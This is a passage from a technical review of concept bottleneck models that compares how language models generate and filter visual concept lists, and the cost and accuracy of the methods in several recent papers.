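In *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) built their attribute-formed model, ALBM, from LaBo's concepts. In ALBM, every class has one description for each of a shared list of characteristics, such as colour, beak or tail, so adding a class requires only a new set of descriptions. The classifier scores each class only on its own descriptions, so it can't recognise a tiger by a jungle concept that came from another class.

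GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, builds the list in four steps:

1. It summarises. For each class in turn, GPT-4o names the characteristic that each LaBo concept describes. The prompt includes the names already in use and asks the model to reuse them, so that "nose" and "snout" don't both end up on the list.
2. It removes duplicates. A second prompt merges any synonyms that remain.
3. It removes unsuitable characteristics. GPT-4o decides which ones are visible in photographs and drops those that aren't, such as smell. Zhang and colleagues then delete characteristics that only a few classes have.
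4. It supplements. Where a class lacks a description for one of the remaining characteristics, GPT-4o writes it.

ALBM therefore has an explicit check for non-visual facts, which Label-Free CBM and LaBo lack. The check takes little work because it covers a short list of characteristics (55 for ImageNet, 12 for a dataset of pets) instead of thousands of concepts. However, it comes before GPT-4o writes the missing descriptions, so it can't catch faults in them. One of the highest-weighted concepts for the Boeing 727-200 is "a variant of the Boeing 727 series", listed under the characteristic "model". The 12 characteristics for pets include "breed", even though the classes are breeds.

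Zhang and colleagues compared ALBM's concept set with LaBo's on the same CLIP features, using 16 training images per class. When the classifier could use all the concepts for every class, ALBM's set averaged 77.2% over eight datasets and LaBo's 71.7%. When each class could use only its own concepts, the lead shrank from 5.5 points to one, with 70.4% for ALBM's set and 69.4% for LaBo's. Neither comparison isolates the effect of cleaning, since GPT-4o also wrote new descriptions. The 5.5-point lead may also not be real, because Zhang and colleagues report 45.5% for LaBo on CIFAR-100, whereas Yang and colleagues reported 77.67% with the same number of images. Yang and colleagues' own LaBo results for the eight datasets average 79.8%, higher than ALBM's 77.2%.

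### Parts, attributes and mutual information

*Rounded or Streamlined Head?* divides each object into parts before asking for attributes. For example, after a language model lists the visible parts of a lemur, a second prompt requests features that help distinguish its tail in a photo. The answers must be short noun phrases about that part only, without repeating its name. This should keep the model from producing non-visual facts and overloaded phrases. The deduplication tool SemHash then removes concepts whose text similarity to another concept exceeds 0.9, the same threshold as in Label-Free CBM.

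The next filter uses images with captions. For each concept, X is CLIP's similarity between an image and the concept, and Y records whether a language model finds that the caption fits the concept. The filter computes their mutual information,

MI(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is the amount by which knowing the caption reduces uncertainty about CLIP's score. The method keeps the K concepts with the highest values.

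Suppose, as an invented example, that CLIP's scores are only "high" or "low" and that half of the captions fit "hooked beak". If the score agrees with the caption for 90% of the images in each half, H(X) is 1 bit, H(X|Y) is 0.47 and the mutual information is 0.53. The mutual information is zero if they agree for only 50%, or if the concept fits every caption or none. Filtering by mutual information therefore penalises absent concepts, universal concepts and those that CLIP can't recognise, which makes it stricter than a cutoff on CLIP's highest scores.

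The measure also favours common concepts. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of Y, so a concept that fits 1% of the captions can reach at most 0.08 bits, even if CLIP recognises it perfectly. In a dataset with hundreds of classes, an attribute specific to one class would rank below a moderately reliable attribute that many classes share. A visible feature that people rarely mention in captions would also score low.

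In the last step, people check a random sample of concepts against the images. Some awkward phrases remain. For example, the published concepts for gulls include "bulky sea-gull mass", which names the kind of bird it is supposed to describe.

The paper also helps answer how many concepts per class a bottleneck needs to classify well, which Mehra and colleagues' coreset experiment left open. With CLIP as the image model, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 52.3% with one concept per class to 82.8% with five. On the CUB birds, it rose from 50.0% to 65.3%, and to 67.8% with ten. However, extra concept scores help a linear layer regardless of what the concepts describe.

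### Adding concepts for classes that the model confuses

The filters described so far can only remove poor concepts from a list. If no answer mentioned the feature that separates two similar birds, filtering cannot add it. *Self-Evolving Visual Concept Library using Vision-Language Critics* (Sehgal, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with ESCHER, a method that requests new concepts based on which classes the bottleneck model confuses.

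ESCHER starts with an ordinary concept set from GPT-3.5 and trains a bottleneck on it. It then uses CLIP's scores, passed through the bottleneck, as the critic. It counts how often two classes both appear among the top three predictions for an image, which requires no labels. It samples about 50 of the most confused pairs and asks GPT-3.5 for visual features that would distinguish each pair. The prompt contains the current concepts for both classes and, if the pair has come up before, the earlier suggestions and how much confusion remained after them. Each request usually adds two to five concepts to the set. The cycle repeats 60 times in the main experiment. ESCHER gradually lowers the priority of pairs that recur, since CLIP may be unable to tell them apart.

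The prompt has GPT-3.5 write its reasoning in a separate field. Without that field, the model often merged the explanation with the concept, and the result was too long for CLIP's text encoder. The separate field prevents these overlong concepts, whereas Label-Free CBM filters them out by length.

Chiquier and colleagues used a similar loop a year earlier. They started from random words, had a language model rewrite the attributes and kept a new version if it reduced the classification loss. The language model never saw the class names. The method rewrites the attributes of one class at a time, which Sehgal and colleagues consider impractical for more than about 20 classes.

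Sehgal and colleagues tested which parts of ESCHER matter by adding it to LM4CV, an existing concept bottleneck method.

| Concepts used with LM4CV | CIFAR-100 | CUB birds | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial set | 84.48% | 63.26% | 86.84% |
| Three times as many, without feedback | 86.91% | 66.09% | 86.84% |
| Full ESCHER | 89.63% | 83.17% | 93.76% |
| ESCHER without the history of earlier suggestions | 86.73% | 81.58% | 88.09% |
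| ESCHER without the history and with random scores from the critic | 86.76% | 82.41% | 88.12% |

Sampling more concepts in the ordinary way helps much less than ESCHER does, so the gain doesn't come only from having more concepts. The last two rows don't support Sehgal and colleagues' claim that the critic is responsible, because without the history, replacing the critic's scores with random ones makes almost no difference and slightly helps on the birds. Most of the improvement on birds seems to come from asking how two classes differ, even when the program picks the pair at random. On CIFAR-100 and the cars, a substantial gain appears only when the critic and the history are used together.

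The 20-point gain on birds also depends on a weak starting point. With a smaller CLIP model and a different language model, ESCHER raised LM4CV's accuracy from 70.90% to 77.17%. Adding ESCHER to LaBo with 16 images per class changed accuracy by about a point at most, with a slight drop on CIFAR-100. A full run takes hours, and the team estimates that 50 rounds use about 12.8 million tokens.

### Lost distinctions and non-visual descriptions

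A similarity threshold can delete concepts that a classifier needs. In CIFAR-10, Label-Free CBM removed both "a large boxy body" and "a large, muscular body" because each was too similar to "a large body". The first describes a truck and the second a horse, but "a large body" describes both. The filter compares only text, so it can't detect when an adjective it discards separates two classes. This problem is more likely in fine-grained datasets, since bird species may differ only in the colour of one part and phrases such as "black crown" and "white crown" share most of their wording. *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* reduces the risk by also flagging concepts above the threshold for human review.

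Removing non-visual facts has a different drawback, because CLIP uses them. In *If CLIP Could Talk*, Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024) trained a language model to write descriptions that a given model would match closely to photographs of a class. They did this for CLIP and six similar models on each of six datasets, and in 33 of the 42 cases the descriptions classified images better than a standard set of 80 generic phrases. ChatGPT then sorted the descriptions by content, agreeing with the researchers' judgement more than 86% of the time.

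Many of the successful descriptions, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the class name, contained no useful information. Such descriptions produced much of the improvement in 26 of the 33 cases. In 19 cases, informative descriptions alone raised accuracy, and in 15 of these, non-visual information such as habitat was the main factor or a significant one. For CLIP on flowers, accuracy was 73.54% with non-visual descriptions, 66.92% with visual ones and 63.31% with the generic phrases. On birds, visual descriptions did better, at 53.40%, while non-visual ones reached 50.36%, slightly below the generic phrases.

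These descriptions generally included the class name, so the experiment shows that "North American" can help CLIP when it is attached to "bobolink", but not that it would work as a concept by itself. Still, CLIP learned from internet captions, which mention where a flower grows as well as what it looks like, so it may give "native to Europe" a high score for the right flowers. A filter based on CLIP's scores would then keep the phrase. Detecting that the phrase is non-visual takes a person or a language model that judges the text, as in ALBM.

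## One prompt per class or one prompt per image: cost and gain

The filters described so far work on text generated from a class name. LLaVA, unlike GPT-3, also accepts images, so it could describe the tigers in the dataset instead of tigers in general. Mehra and colleagues tried this with one image per class and with every training image, and compared both with their standard prompt.

### Three ways of prompting LLaVA

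The standard prompt gives LLaVA only the class name, once per class.

The one-image version adds a typical picture of the class without changing the number of prompts. Mehra and colleagues embed all the images of a class with CLIP and take the one nearest the cluster's centre. They show LLaVA this image and ask for distinct attributes "for such an image of" the class.

In the image-level version, Mehra and colleagues give LLaVA every training image with its class name and prompt it for the distinct visual attributes of that image. They pool the answers by class and keep the most frequent attributes that are unique to the class.

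An invented example shows how the pooling could work for the 500 tigers in CIFAR-100:

| Attribute | Tiger answers containing it | Also listed for another class? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange fur | 430 | yes, for foxes | no |
| black stripes | 410 | yes, for three bees | no |
| striped face | 160 | no | yes |
| white cheeks | 90 | no | yes |
| lying in tall grass | 70 | no | yes |
| torn left ear | 1 | no | no, too rare |

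Counting how often an attribute appears across a class's images removes details of a single animal, such as a torn ear. However, the uniqueness rule becomes much stricter, because the tiger's attributes now have to be absent from 49,500 other answers instead of 99. If one stray answer is enough to disqualify an attribute, the tiger can lose "stripes" even when only three answers about bees mention them.

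### Whether the gain exceeds the noise

Mehra and colleagues compared the three versions on CIFAR-100 with 90% of the data removed. As before, the figures are the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on the resulting coreset, averaged over three runs. The version without labels uses the classes CLIP predicts instead of the true ones.

| What LLaVA receives | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
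| Class name only | 51.85 ± 0.51 | 49.91 ± 0.96 |
| Class name and one central image | 51.68 ± 0.45 | 50.22 ± 0.16 |
| Class name and each training image | 52.47 ± 0.39 | 51.05 ± 0.93 |

Image-level prompting did best in both columns, beating the class-name prompt by 0.62 points with labels and 1.14 without. Neither lead is clearly larger than the noise. If the spreads are standard deviations, the gap would have to be about 1.0 point with labels and 2.1 without to be significant in an ordinary t-test on three runs per method. Using the team's other figure for the class-name prompt, 51.58, widens the first gap to 0.89 points, but that is still too small. The two leads are in the same direction, but they aren't fully independent because both columns use the same images and generator.

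Using the single central image had no consistent effect on accuracy, lowering it by 0.17 points with labels and raising it by 0.31 without them. Mehra and colleagues write that this version beats the class-name prompt "in most cases", but in this comparison it did so in one of two cases.

Even if the image-level gain is real, it may not come from the images. The image-level prompt is the only one of the three that specifies *visual* attributes, and the other two could do so without extra compute. It also produces 500 answers per class, so the team can pick attributes by frequency, which isn't possible with the class-name prompt's single answer. Repeating the class-name prompt 20 times per class, with the word "visual" added, and counting the attributes would separate these effects. At LLaVA's speed, that would take under two hours.

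The possible gain from prompting once per image is also small compared with what the class-name prompt already achieves. Class-level concepts beat a random subset by 7.1 points, and image-level concepts beat it by 7.7.

### The cost of each version

At about three seconds per prompt on one GPU, generating the concepts takes:

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | One prompt per class | One prompt per image |
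|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 30 seconds | 42 hours |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 5 minutes | 42 hours |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1.28 million | 50 minutes | 44 days |

Mehra and colleagues report about nine hours for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100, rather than 42. That is 0.65 seconds per image, so they probably used several GPUs or ran LLaVA on batches of images. They report five minutes for the class-name prompt "without parallel computation", so the two times may not be comparable. At 0.65 seconds per image, ImageNet would still take nearly ten days.

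If a prompt takes t seconds, prompting once per class takes t × C seconds for C classes, and prompting once per image takes t × N seconds for N training images. Prompting once per image therefore takes N/C times as long. This ratio is the average number of images per class, which is 500 for CIFAR-100, 1,280 for ImageNet and 5,000 for CIFAR-10. Doubling the number of images per class doubles the time for image-level prompting and leaves the time for class-level prompting unchanged.

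Image-level prompting is too slow for choosing a coreset from a large dataset. Describing every ImageNet image would take about 1,070 GPU-hours, while the full training run that the coreset is meant to avoid takes 8 to 16. Mehra and colleagues therefore kept the class-name prompt. They also found SpLiCE, which describes each image with words from a fixed list, to be slow, taking up to three hours for 50,000 images.

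Prompting once per image is easier to justify for a small dataset whose concepts will be used for years. At three seconds per image, the roughly 4,800 bird photographs that Debole and colleagues used for training would take about four hours. A generator is also least likely to describe a class's appearance correctly from its name alone when the dataset is this small and specialised.

The team also objects that clustering for the one-image version could take a lot of computation on ImageNet. This objection is less convincing, because with one cluster per class the centre is the average embedding, and the method already has to compute all the embeddings to score the concepts. Finding the image nearest the centre takes one more pass over those embeddings.

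LLaVA could also describe 20 random images per class, rather than one or all of them. For CIFAR-100, this would take 2,000 prompts, or 100 minutes on one GPU. An attribute that LLaVA mentions for 60% of a class's images would appear in about 12 of the 20 answers, give or take two, which is enough to rank it above the rare ones. The image-level version needs 50,000 answers to fill a bottleneck that, at five concepts per class, has room for only 400 attributes besides the class names.

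### What pictures add and what they bring in by mistake

An image in the prompt shows which meaning of an ambiguous class name, such as "mouse", is intended. It also makes the description less likely to include details that are too small to see, such as whiskers in CIFAR-100's tiny photographs. Images also help when a dataset shows familiar things from an unusual angle, as satellite pictures of airports do. A list of attributes based only on the word "airport" might include check-in desks.

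Images also show an object's surroundings. A classifier may well use the sea behind a ship, but the explanation would not show this if the concept set lacked "open water". In a plain bottleneck, the weight for the sea would be spread over other concepts with similar CLIP scores, and the explanation would attribute the sea's contribution to the hull.

Individual descriptions can also expose wrong labels, as with the low-scoring airplanes to which LLaVA gave the attributes of ships. For reasons like this, Mehra and colleagues expect image-level concepts to be more informative about how difficult a particular image is. But their pooling step discards most of that information. If 50 of the 5,000 airplanes in CIFAR-10 look like ships, their attributes are too rare to be kept after counting, and the bottleneck gets the attributes of ordinary airplanes.

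However, a picture also contains many things unrelated to its class. A single central image is the riskiest source, because one photograph of a tiger on a rock gives LLaVA no evidence of whether the rock matters. Pooling many images removes such incidental details unless they recur across the dataset. If most of the tigers and no other animals were photographed in one zoo, "concrete wall" will be frequent for tigers, and the uniqueness rule may even favour it. Koh and colleagues' test on birds with shuffled backgrounds shows how much accuracy a model can lose when such a correlation no longer holds.

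Keeping "concrete wall" in the concept set helps users audit a classifier, because they can then see if it puts a large weight on the wall, but users who want a classifier that works outside the zoo should delete the concept.

### Four example images per class

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) take a middle course in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their method, PS-CBM, gives GPT-4o each class's name and four images of it. The first image is random, and each later one is the image whose CLIP embedding is farthest from those already chosen. PS-CBM therefore looks for varied images, whereas Mehra and colleagues choose a typical one. This approach also tends to find outliers, which may be why Zhao and colleagues switch to random images for noisy datasets such as Food-101.

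Zhao and colleagues ask GPT-4o for features "typically present across most samples, even if not in every image", so the model has to do the generalising that Mehra and colleagues do by counting. Each feature must be a concrete visual description of at most 35 characters. For dogs in CIFAR-10, the answers include "a snout", "floppy ears", "pointed ears" and "a wagging tail", although a photograph can't show wagging. Zhao and colleagues send each prompt twice and merge the answers. The number of requests still grows with the number of classes, from 200 for CIFAR-100 to 2,000 for ImageNet.

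Cleaning relies on CLIP's scores for the training images. PS-CBM first drops a concept if its four highest similarities to images of its class average 0.20 or less. It then looks for duplicates, but compares the concepts' scores instead of their wording. Write a_i for the list of scores that concept i receives over all the training images. Two concepts count as duplicates if

Q_ij = (a_i · a_j) / (‖a_i‖ ‖a_j‖)

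exceeds a threshold between 0.9996 and 0.9999. The program keeps the concept with the most duplicates, deletes those duplicates, and repeats until it has dealt with the whole list. A surviving concept is assigned to every class that any of its duplicates came from.

The threshold is so close to 1 because CLIP's similarities are all positive and lie in a narrow band. For example, if one concept scores 0.22, 0.25 and 0.20 on three images and another scores 0.25, 0.21 and 0.22 (invented numbers), Q is 0.991 even though the two concepts score highest on different images. Subtracting each concept's average score first would lower Q to −0.35. Still, comparing scores has an advantage over the text comparison in Label-Free CBM, because "black crown" and "white crown" can both be kept if CLIP scores them differently.

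The resulting concept set is partly shared. On CIFAR-10, "hooves" belongs to both deer and horses, while "horizontal stabilizers" belongs only to airplanes. Mehra and colleagues' rule would have deleted "hooves". PS-CBM keeps shared concepts and allows at most K exclusive ones per class, with K tuned for each dataset. Accuracy rises sharply when K goes from zero to one and levels off after two. A class seems to need one or two concepts of its own, after which shared concepts work just as well.

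PS-CBM trains a concept layer on labels it creates automatically. An image gets the label 1 for a concept if the concept is assigned to the image's class and the CLIP similarity between the image and the concept exceeds 0.20. Otherwise it gets 0. A sparse linear layer then predicts the class from the concept layer's outputs.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on eleven datasets, including textures, satellite images and skin lesions. With a small CLIP image encoder, the averages were as follows:

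| Method | Average accuracy | Average number of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| PS-CBM | 78.4% | 545 |
| Linear probe | 76.3% | none |
| LaBo | 75.1% | 7,900 |
| Label-Free CBM | 72.2% | 718 |

(These accuracies are averages of the eleven individual results. The published averages differ from them, by 2.3 points in LaBo's case.)

A bottleneck that beats a linear probe on the same embeddings is surprising, but the concept labels could explain it in two ways. The labels come from a different CLIP encoder, so PS-CBM learns from a second model the probe doesn't use. They also depend on the class. A concept exclusive to tigers can be labelled 1 only in tiger images, so the concept layer can predict that label by recognising tigers, whatever the concept describes. With a much larger image encoder, the lead over the probe shrinks to 0.6 points (87.4% against 86.8%), which would fit the first explanation.

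Zhao and colleagues also propose a measure that rewards small concept sets:

CEA = accuracy / (log_k m)^0.25

Here m is the number of concepts and k is log₂ of the number of classes, rounded up, which is the fewest yes-or-no concepts that could tell the classes apart. For CIFAR-100, k is 7. On this dataset, LaBo uses 5,000 concepts and has an accuracy of 68.1% but a CEA of 47.1%, while PS-CBM has an accuracy of 72.1% and a CEA of 53.6%. The measure counts the whole concept set, so it doesn't show how many concepts a user has to read to understand one prediction.

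None of this shows that the four images helped, because Zhao and colleagues varied K, the similarity threshold and the way classes share concepts, but did not run PS-CBM with the same prompt and no images. Their closest evidence is the average CLIP similarity between concepts and the images of their classes. On satellite scenes it is 0.255 for PS-CBM, 0.222 for LaBo and 0.208 for Label-Free CBM, and PS-CBM also scores highest on textures and human actions. The images may have raised its scores by keeping GPT-4o to visible features. But the scores could also be higher because GPT-4o is a much newer model than the GPT-3 versions behind the other two concept sets, or because PS-CBM had already removed concepts with low CLIP similarity.

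Raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.25 lowers average accuracy from 78.4% to 72.7%. At 0.30, only 145 concepts remain and accuracy falls to 57.6%. These drops are many times larger than any gain Mehra and colleagues got from showing images to LLaVA, although the two experiments measure different accuracies.

### Describing every image at prediction time

The methods above use the generator only to build the concept set. Classifying a new photograph then requires only CLIP or another image encoder and some multiplication. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed concept set. Its method, CaBM, uses a generative vision-language model to describe every image, including each new one, and predicts the class from the description alone.

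Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, usually writes five captions per image. The prompt contains a checklist of attributes such as colour, shape, texture and parts, and discourages naming the object. Cagliyan and colleagues vary the wording of the five captions by raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.5. A program then replaces any remaining class name or group name with a neutral phrase such as "the object". RoBERTa, a text model they fine-tune for the task, assigns class scores to each caption, and the average over the five determines the prediction. For ImageNet, they use three captions from a larger Qwen model.

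The program identifies the concepts last. It deletes candidate phrases from the captions of correctly classified training images and records how far the score of the true class drops. It then groups phrases with similar meanings and ranks the groups by their total effect.

This design needs five captions per image, so CIFAR-100's training images alone require 250,000, compared with 100 answers for the class-name prompt. Each prediction also needs five new captions, which would take 15 seconds of GPU time at LLaVA's three seconds per answer. A 2B model should be faster, but it would still have to caption every new image for as long as the classifier is in use.

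Accuracy depends heavily on the dataset. Cagliyan and colleagues compare CaBM with PS-CBM's results for the small CLIP encoder. Zhao and colleagues also published results for a larger one, which change the picture:

| Dataset | CaBM | PS-CBM, small encoder | PS-CBM, large encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | 89.8% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.1% | 72.1% | 87.3% |
| CUB birds | 76.9% | 70.1% | 85.3% |
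| Food-101 | 93.7% | 83.0% | 93.0% |
| Flowers-102 | 84.2% | 97.9% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 73.9% | 74.0% | 84.5% |

CaBM beats the larger version only on food, and by less than a point. It trails by 15 points on flowers, which suggests that the captions miss differences between petals that an image embedding retains. Cagliyan and colleagues accept that bottlenecks with strong image encoders are often more accurate, and present transparency as CaBM's advantage. The text classifier never receives the image, so it can't use visual information that is missing from the captions. The captions can still be wrong, however. A generator that recognises a cardinal may mention a red crest because cardinals have one, even if a branch hides it, and removing the word "cardinal" leaves the crest in the text.

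Users can correct a caption by editing it. To test how such edits affect accuracy, the team took the 20 classes that CaBM most often got wrong in each of three datasets and added the top-ranked concept of the image's true class to every caption. Accuracy rose from 62.3% to 75.2% on CIFAR-100, from 41.7% to 55.5% on the bird dataset and from 60.6% to 72.8% on the flower dataset. By construction, the added concept pushes the classifier towards the right class, and nobody checked whether it described the image. The test therefore shows that the classifier responds to edits, but it doesn't show that users would get the same gain by typing in what they see.

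In another experiment, Cagliyan and colleagues compared image-level with class-level concepts in VLG-CBM, an existing concept bottleneck model. They replaced its usual concepts, which come from a text-only language model, with the phrases that CaBM had extracted from its captions. With an average of five concepts in use per class, the image-based concepts raised accuracy from 88.55% to 88.87% on CIFAR-10, from 65.73% to 66.13% on CIFAR-100 and from 75.79% to 76.25% on the bird dataset. Unlike Mehra and colleagues, they measured the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model. The gains are consistent across the three datasets, but they are again below a point and reported without spreads. CaBM also used a trained classifier, not just the images, to choose the phrases.

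*Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes LangCBM, which also has a model write about each image but adapts that model to the task. The vision-language model describes the visual concepts in text, and a small additional program extracts the concepts from the text and predicts the class. Fine-tuning, optionally followed by reinforcement learning, makes the descriptions more accurate, whereas CaBM leaves its generator unchanged. LangCBM reaches concept and class accuracy competitive with other bottlenecks, and high accuracy after a user corrects the concepts. It needs compute to train the generator as well as to run it for every prediction.

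## Concepts from larger and smaller models

The generator needs only one prompt per class, so even a large, expensive model is affordable. Three experiments give evidence on whether a stronger generator produces a better concept set, but each also changed something besides the generator.

### LLaVA's attributes and GPT-3's descriptions

Mehra and colleagues replaced LLaVA's attributes with GPT-3's descriptions and repeated their CIFAR-100 test, in which the concepts only help to choose training images for another network. That network reached 51.85 ± 0.51% accuracy with LLaVA's attributes and 51.05 ± 0.71% with GPT-3's descriptions. Without labels, the figures were 49.91 ± 0.96% and 49.85 ± 0.83%. In the main text, they conclude that attributes work better, but in the appendix they call the results comparable. The evidence better supports the appendix, because with three runs per method,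 the gap would have to be about 1.4 points with labels and 2.0 without to be significant, and it was 0.80 and 0.06.

Even a clear lead would be hard to interpret, because the model and the phrase length changed together. LLaVA's attributes were one or a few words long, while GPT-3's concepts were longer, such as "a beautiful insect with colorful wings" for a butterfly. The two missing combinations were longer descriptions from LLaVA and short attributes from GPT-3. It also isn't obvious which model is stronger. GPT-3's largest version has 175 billion parameters and the LLaVA models of 2023 had 7 or 13 billion, but LLaVA is newer and learned from images as well as text.

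Another possible difference is that the LLaVA version includes class names, while the GPT-3 version lacked them if all five of its concepts per class were descriptions. This might account for the 0.80-point difference.

The origin of the GPT-3 concepts is also unclear. The main text credits LaBo, the method of Yang and colleagues, but the appendix credits Yan and colleagues, who published a different paper on language-model attributes in 2023. LaBo is the more likely source, because the main text describes taking a subset of its concepts and the similar surnames are easy to confuse.

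### Three sizes of Qwen in a video classifier

Comparing models from one family removes some of these differences. *Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) does this with MoTIF, a CBM for video. MoTIF cuts a video into short windows and uses CLIP or a similar model to score each window on every concept. It then tracks each concept's scores over time and predicts the class from the result.

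Qwen 3, an open model family, generates the concepts. It receives frames from a few training videos of each class, along with the class label, and lists objects and actions. A filter then removes any concept whose text embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 to another's. Knab and colleagues ran this procedure with three sizes of Qwen on Breakfast (ten classes of cooking videos) and HMDB51 (51 classes of human actions). They used two CLIP image encoders, RN50 and ViT-B/32.

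| Qwen 3 parameters | CLIP encoder | Breakfast accuracy | Breakfast concepts | HMDB51 accuracy | HMDB51 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | RN50 | 55.2% | 338 | 66.2% | 793 |
| 8 billion | RN50 | 54.5% | 330 | 66.8% | 872 |
| 30 billion | RN50 | 55.1% | 258 | 66.2% | 657 |
| 4 billion | ViT-B/32 | 53.3% | 240 | 68.6% | 618 |
| 8 billion | ViT-B/32 | 54.1% | 238 | 68.6% | 662 |
| 30 billion | ViT-B/32 | 52.7% | 193 | 68.5% | 511 |

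The largest model never gives the highest accuracy, but the differences are at most 1.4 points. On Breakfast, accuracy with the 30-billion-parameter model varies by about six or seven points between train–test splits. All three sizes were tested on the same splits, so comparing them split by split might be more precise, but Knab and colleagues report only averages for the two smaller models.

The comparison is complicated because the 30-billion-parameter model's lists are 17% to 24% shorter than the 4-billion-parameter model's after filtering. More concept scores give a classifier more information, so the largest model may have matched the others because its individual concepts were better. Alternatively, accuracy may have already levelled off, so the smaller models' extra concepts added nothing.

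In another experiment, the team kept the 30-billion model but made the similarity filter stricter, which left fewer concepts. With RN50 on Breakfast, accuracy fell from 55.1% with 258 concepts to 51.5% with 88 and 39.5% with 24. Between 88 and 258 concepts, each doubling added about 2.3 points. If that rate continued, the 4-billion model's 80 extra concepts would add about 0.9 points, more than the difference between the three sizes in that column. The true effect is probably smaller, since the gains shrink as the list grows.

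Parameter counts are an imperfect guide to strength here as well. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. It uses about 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 8-billion-parameter model.

Knab and colleagues tried GPT-5, a much stronger model, but asked it for a shorter list of concepts and showed it no videos. The next table compares the concepts from Qwen and GPT-5 using the same scoring model, a CLIP-like network called PE-L/14. The table gives ranges because the number of Qwen concepts left after filtering depends on the scoring model and the training split. The UCF101 videos show sports and other human activities, and the SSv2 videos show people handling objects.

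| Dataset | GPT-5 concepts | Accuracy with GPT-5 | Qwen 3 30B concepts | Accuracy with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 223 | 83.6% | 186–366 | 83.2% |
| HMDB51 | 150 | 79.6% | 481–1,217 | 81.8% |
| UCF101 | 166 | 95.4% | 729–2,075 | 97.0% |
| SSv2 | 284 | 30.0% | 1,748–2,325 | 37.3% |

Accuracy is about the same where the lists are of similar length, and Qwen leads only where its list is several times longer. Knab and colleagues attribute GPT-5's lower results to its smaller and less complete lists. The table therefore gives no reason to think Qwen is the better generator, though seeing the videos may also have helped Qwen.

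### New concepts in a classifier trained on old ones

*Flexible CBM* tests newer generators in a different way. In an ordinary bottleneck, replacing the concept list means training the weights again. Du, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, avoid this with a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another one. If qⱼ is the image's score on concept j and tⱼ is the embedding of the concept's text, then

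logits = Σⱼ qⱼ · h(tⱼ)

The hypernetwork h turns a concept's text embedding into one weight per class, so a new concept gets its weights from its wording. A further step sets most of the weights to zero.

Du and colleagues trained h on Label-Free CBM's GPT-3 concepts. They then used the same prompt templates to get new lists from DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, and replaced the entire old list without retraining h. (The layer that produces the scores qⱼ has one output per concept, so they presumably had to fit it to each new list.) With a large CLIP image encoder, the results were:

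| Dataset | GPT-3, used in training | DeepSeek-V3, no retraining | GPT-4o, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.21% | 94.89% | 94.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.63% | 62.27% | 59.67% |
| CUB birds | 80.52% | 23.06% | 28.69% |
| Places365 | 51.39% | 37.24% | 35.70% |
| ImageNet | 80.62% | 51.70% | 50.56% |

The hypernetwork learned its weights from GPT-3's phrases, and the test measures how well those weights carry over to unfamiliar phrases, so these drops don't mean that GPT-3 wrote better concepts. Du and colleagues' variations of the model support this reading. When they kept only the 30 strongest concepts instead of using their method of removing weights, accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the same DeepSeek list fell from 62.27% to 23.61%.

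Comparing the two new lists with each other is fairer, since h had seen neither. DeepSeek-V3's list does better on four of the five datasets, and GPT-4o's does better on the bird dataset. But a list could also do well here because its wording happens to resemble GPT-3's. The ranking can also change with the setup. When the model can't adjust how many weights it keeps, GPT-4o's list does better on CIFAR-10, at 78.13% against 75.58% for DeepSeek-V3's.

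One of the errors does point to a gap in a concept list. The model misclassified an indigo bunting, a bright blue bird, when it used DeepSeek-V3's concepts, which did not include "blue". Mehra and colleagues give "blue" as an example of a poor concept, but it was the most useful one for this bird.

Du and colleagues report that one epoch of fine-tuning adapts the model to a new list. Training a separate classifier on each list until it stopped improving would be a better way to compare the generators.

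### What a fair test would hold fixed

The closest thing to a fair test comes from work on zero-shot classification rather than bottleneck models. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2024) gave four language models the same prompt, which asked for visual features that distinguish each ImageNet class in a photo. CLIP then classified images by their similarity to the descriptions, with no further training.

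| Generator | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.93% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 68.19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.39% |
| GPT-4o | 68.42% |

The newer models did slightly better, but the scores span only 0.49 points, and a small open model came within a quarter of a point of GPT-4o. The newer models' descriptions of a class were also more varied. Sammani and Deligiannis judged that changing the model or the prompt had a very marginal effect.

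Class names probably hid some of the difference between generators. CLIP could hardly reach 68% on a thousand classes from short descriptions alone, so the texts it compared must have included the names. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the names contribute, using GPT-3's descriptions and an older CLIP encoder. ImageNet accuracy was 55.3% with the names alone, 59.5% with names and descriptions, and 15.5% with the descriptions alone. When the names are present, a better generator can increase only the few points that the descriptions add.

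No experiment so far has controlled everything that matters:

| Generators compared | Same prompt? | Same phrase length? | Same number of concepts? | Same filters? | Same scoring model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA and GPT-3 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Three sizes of Qwen 3 | Yes | Not reported | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
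| Four language models on ImageNet | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |

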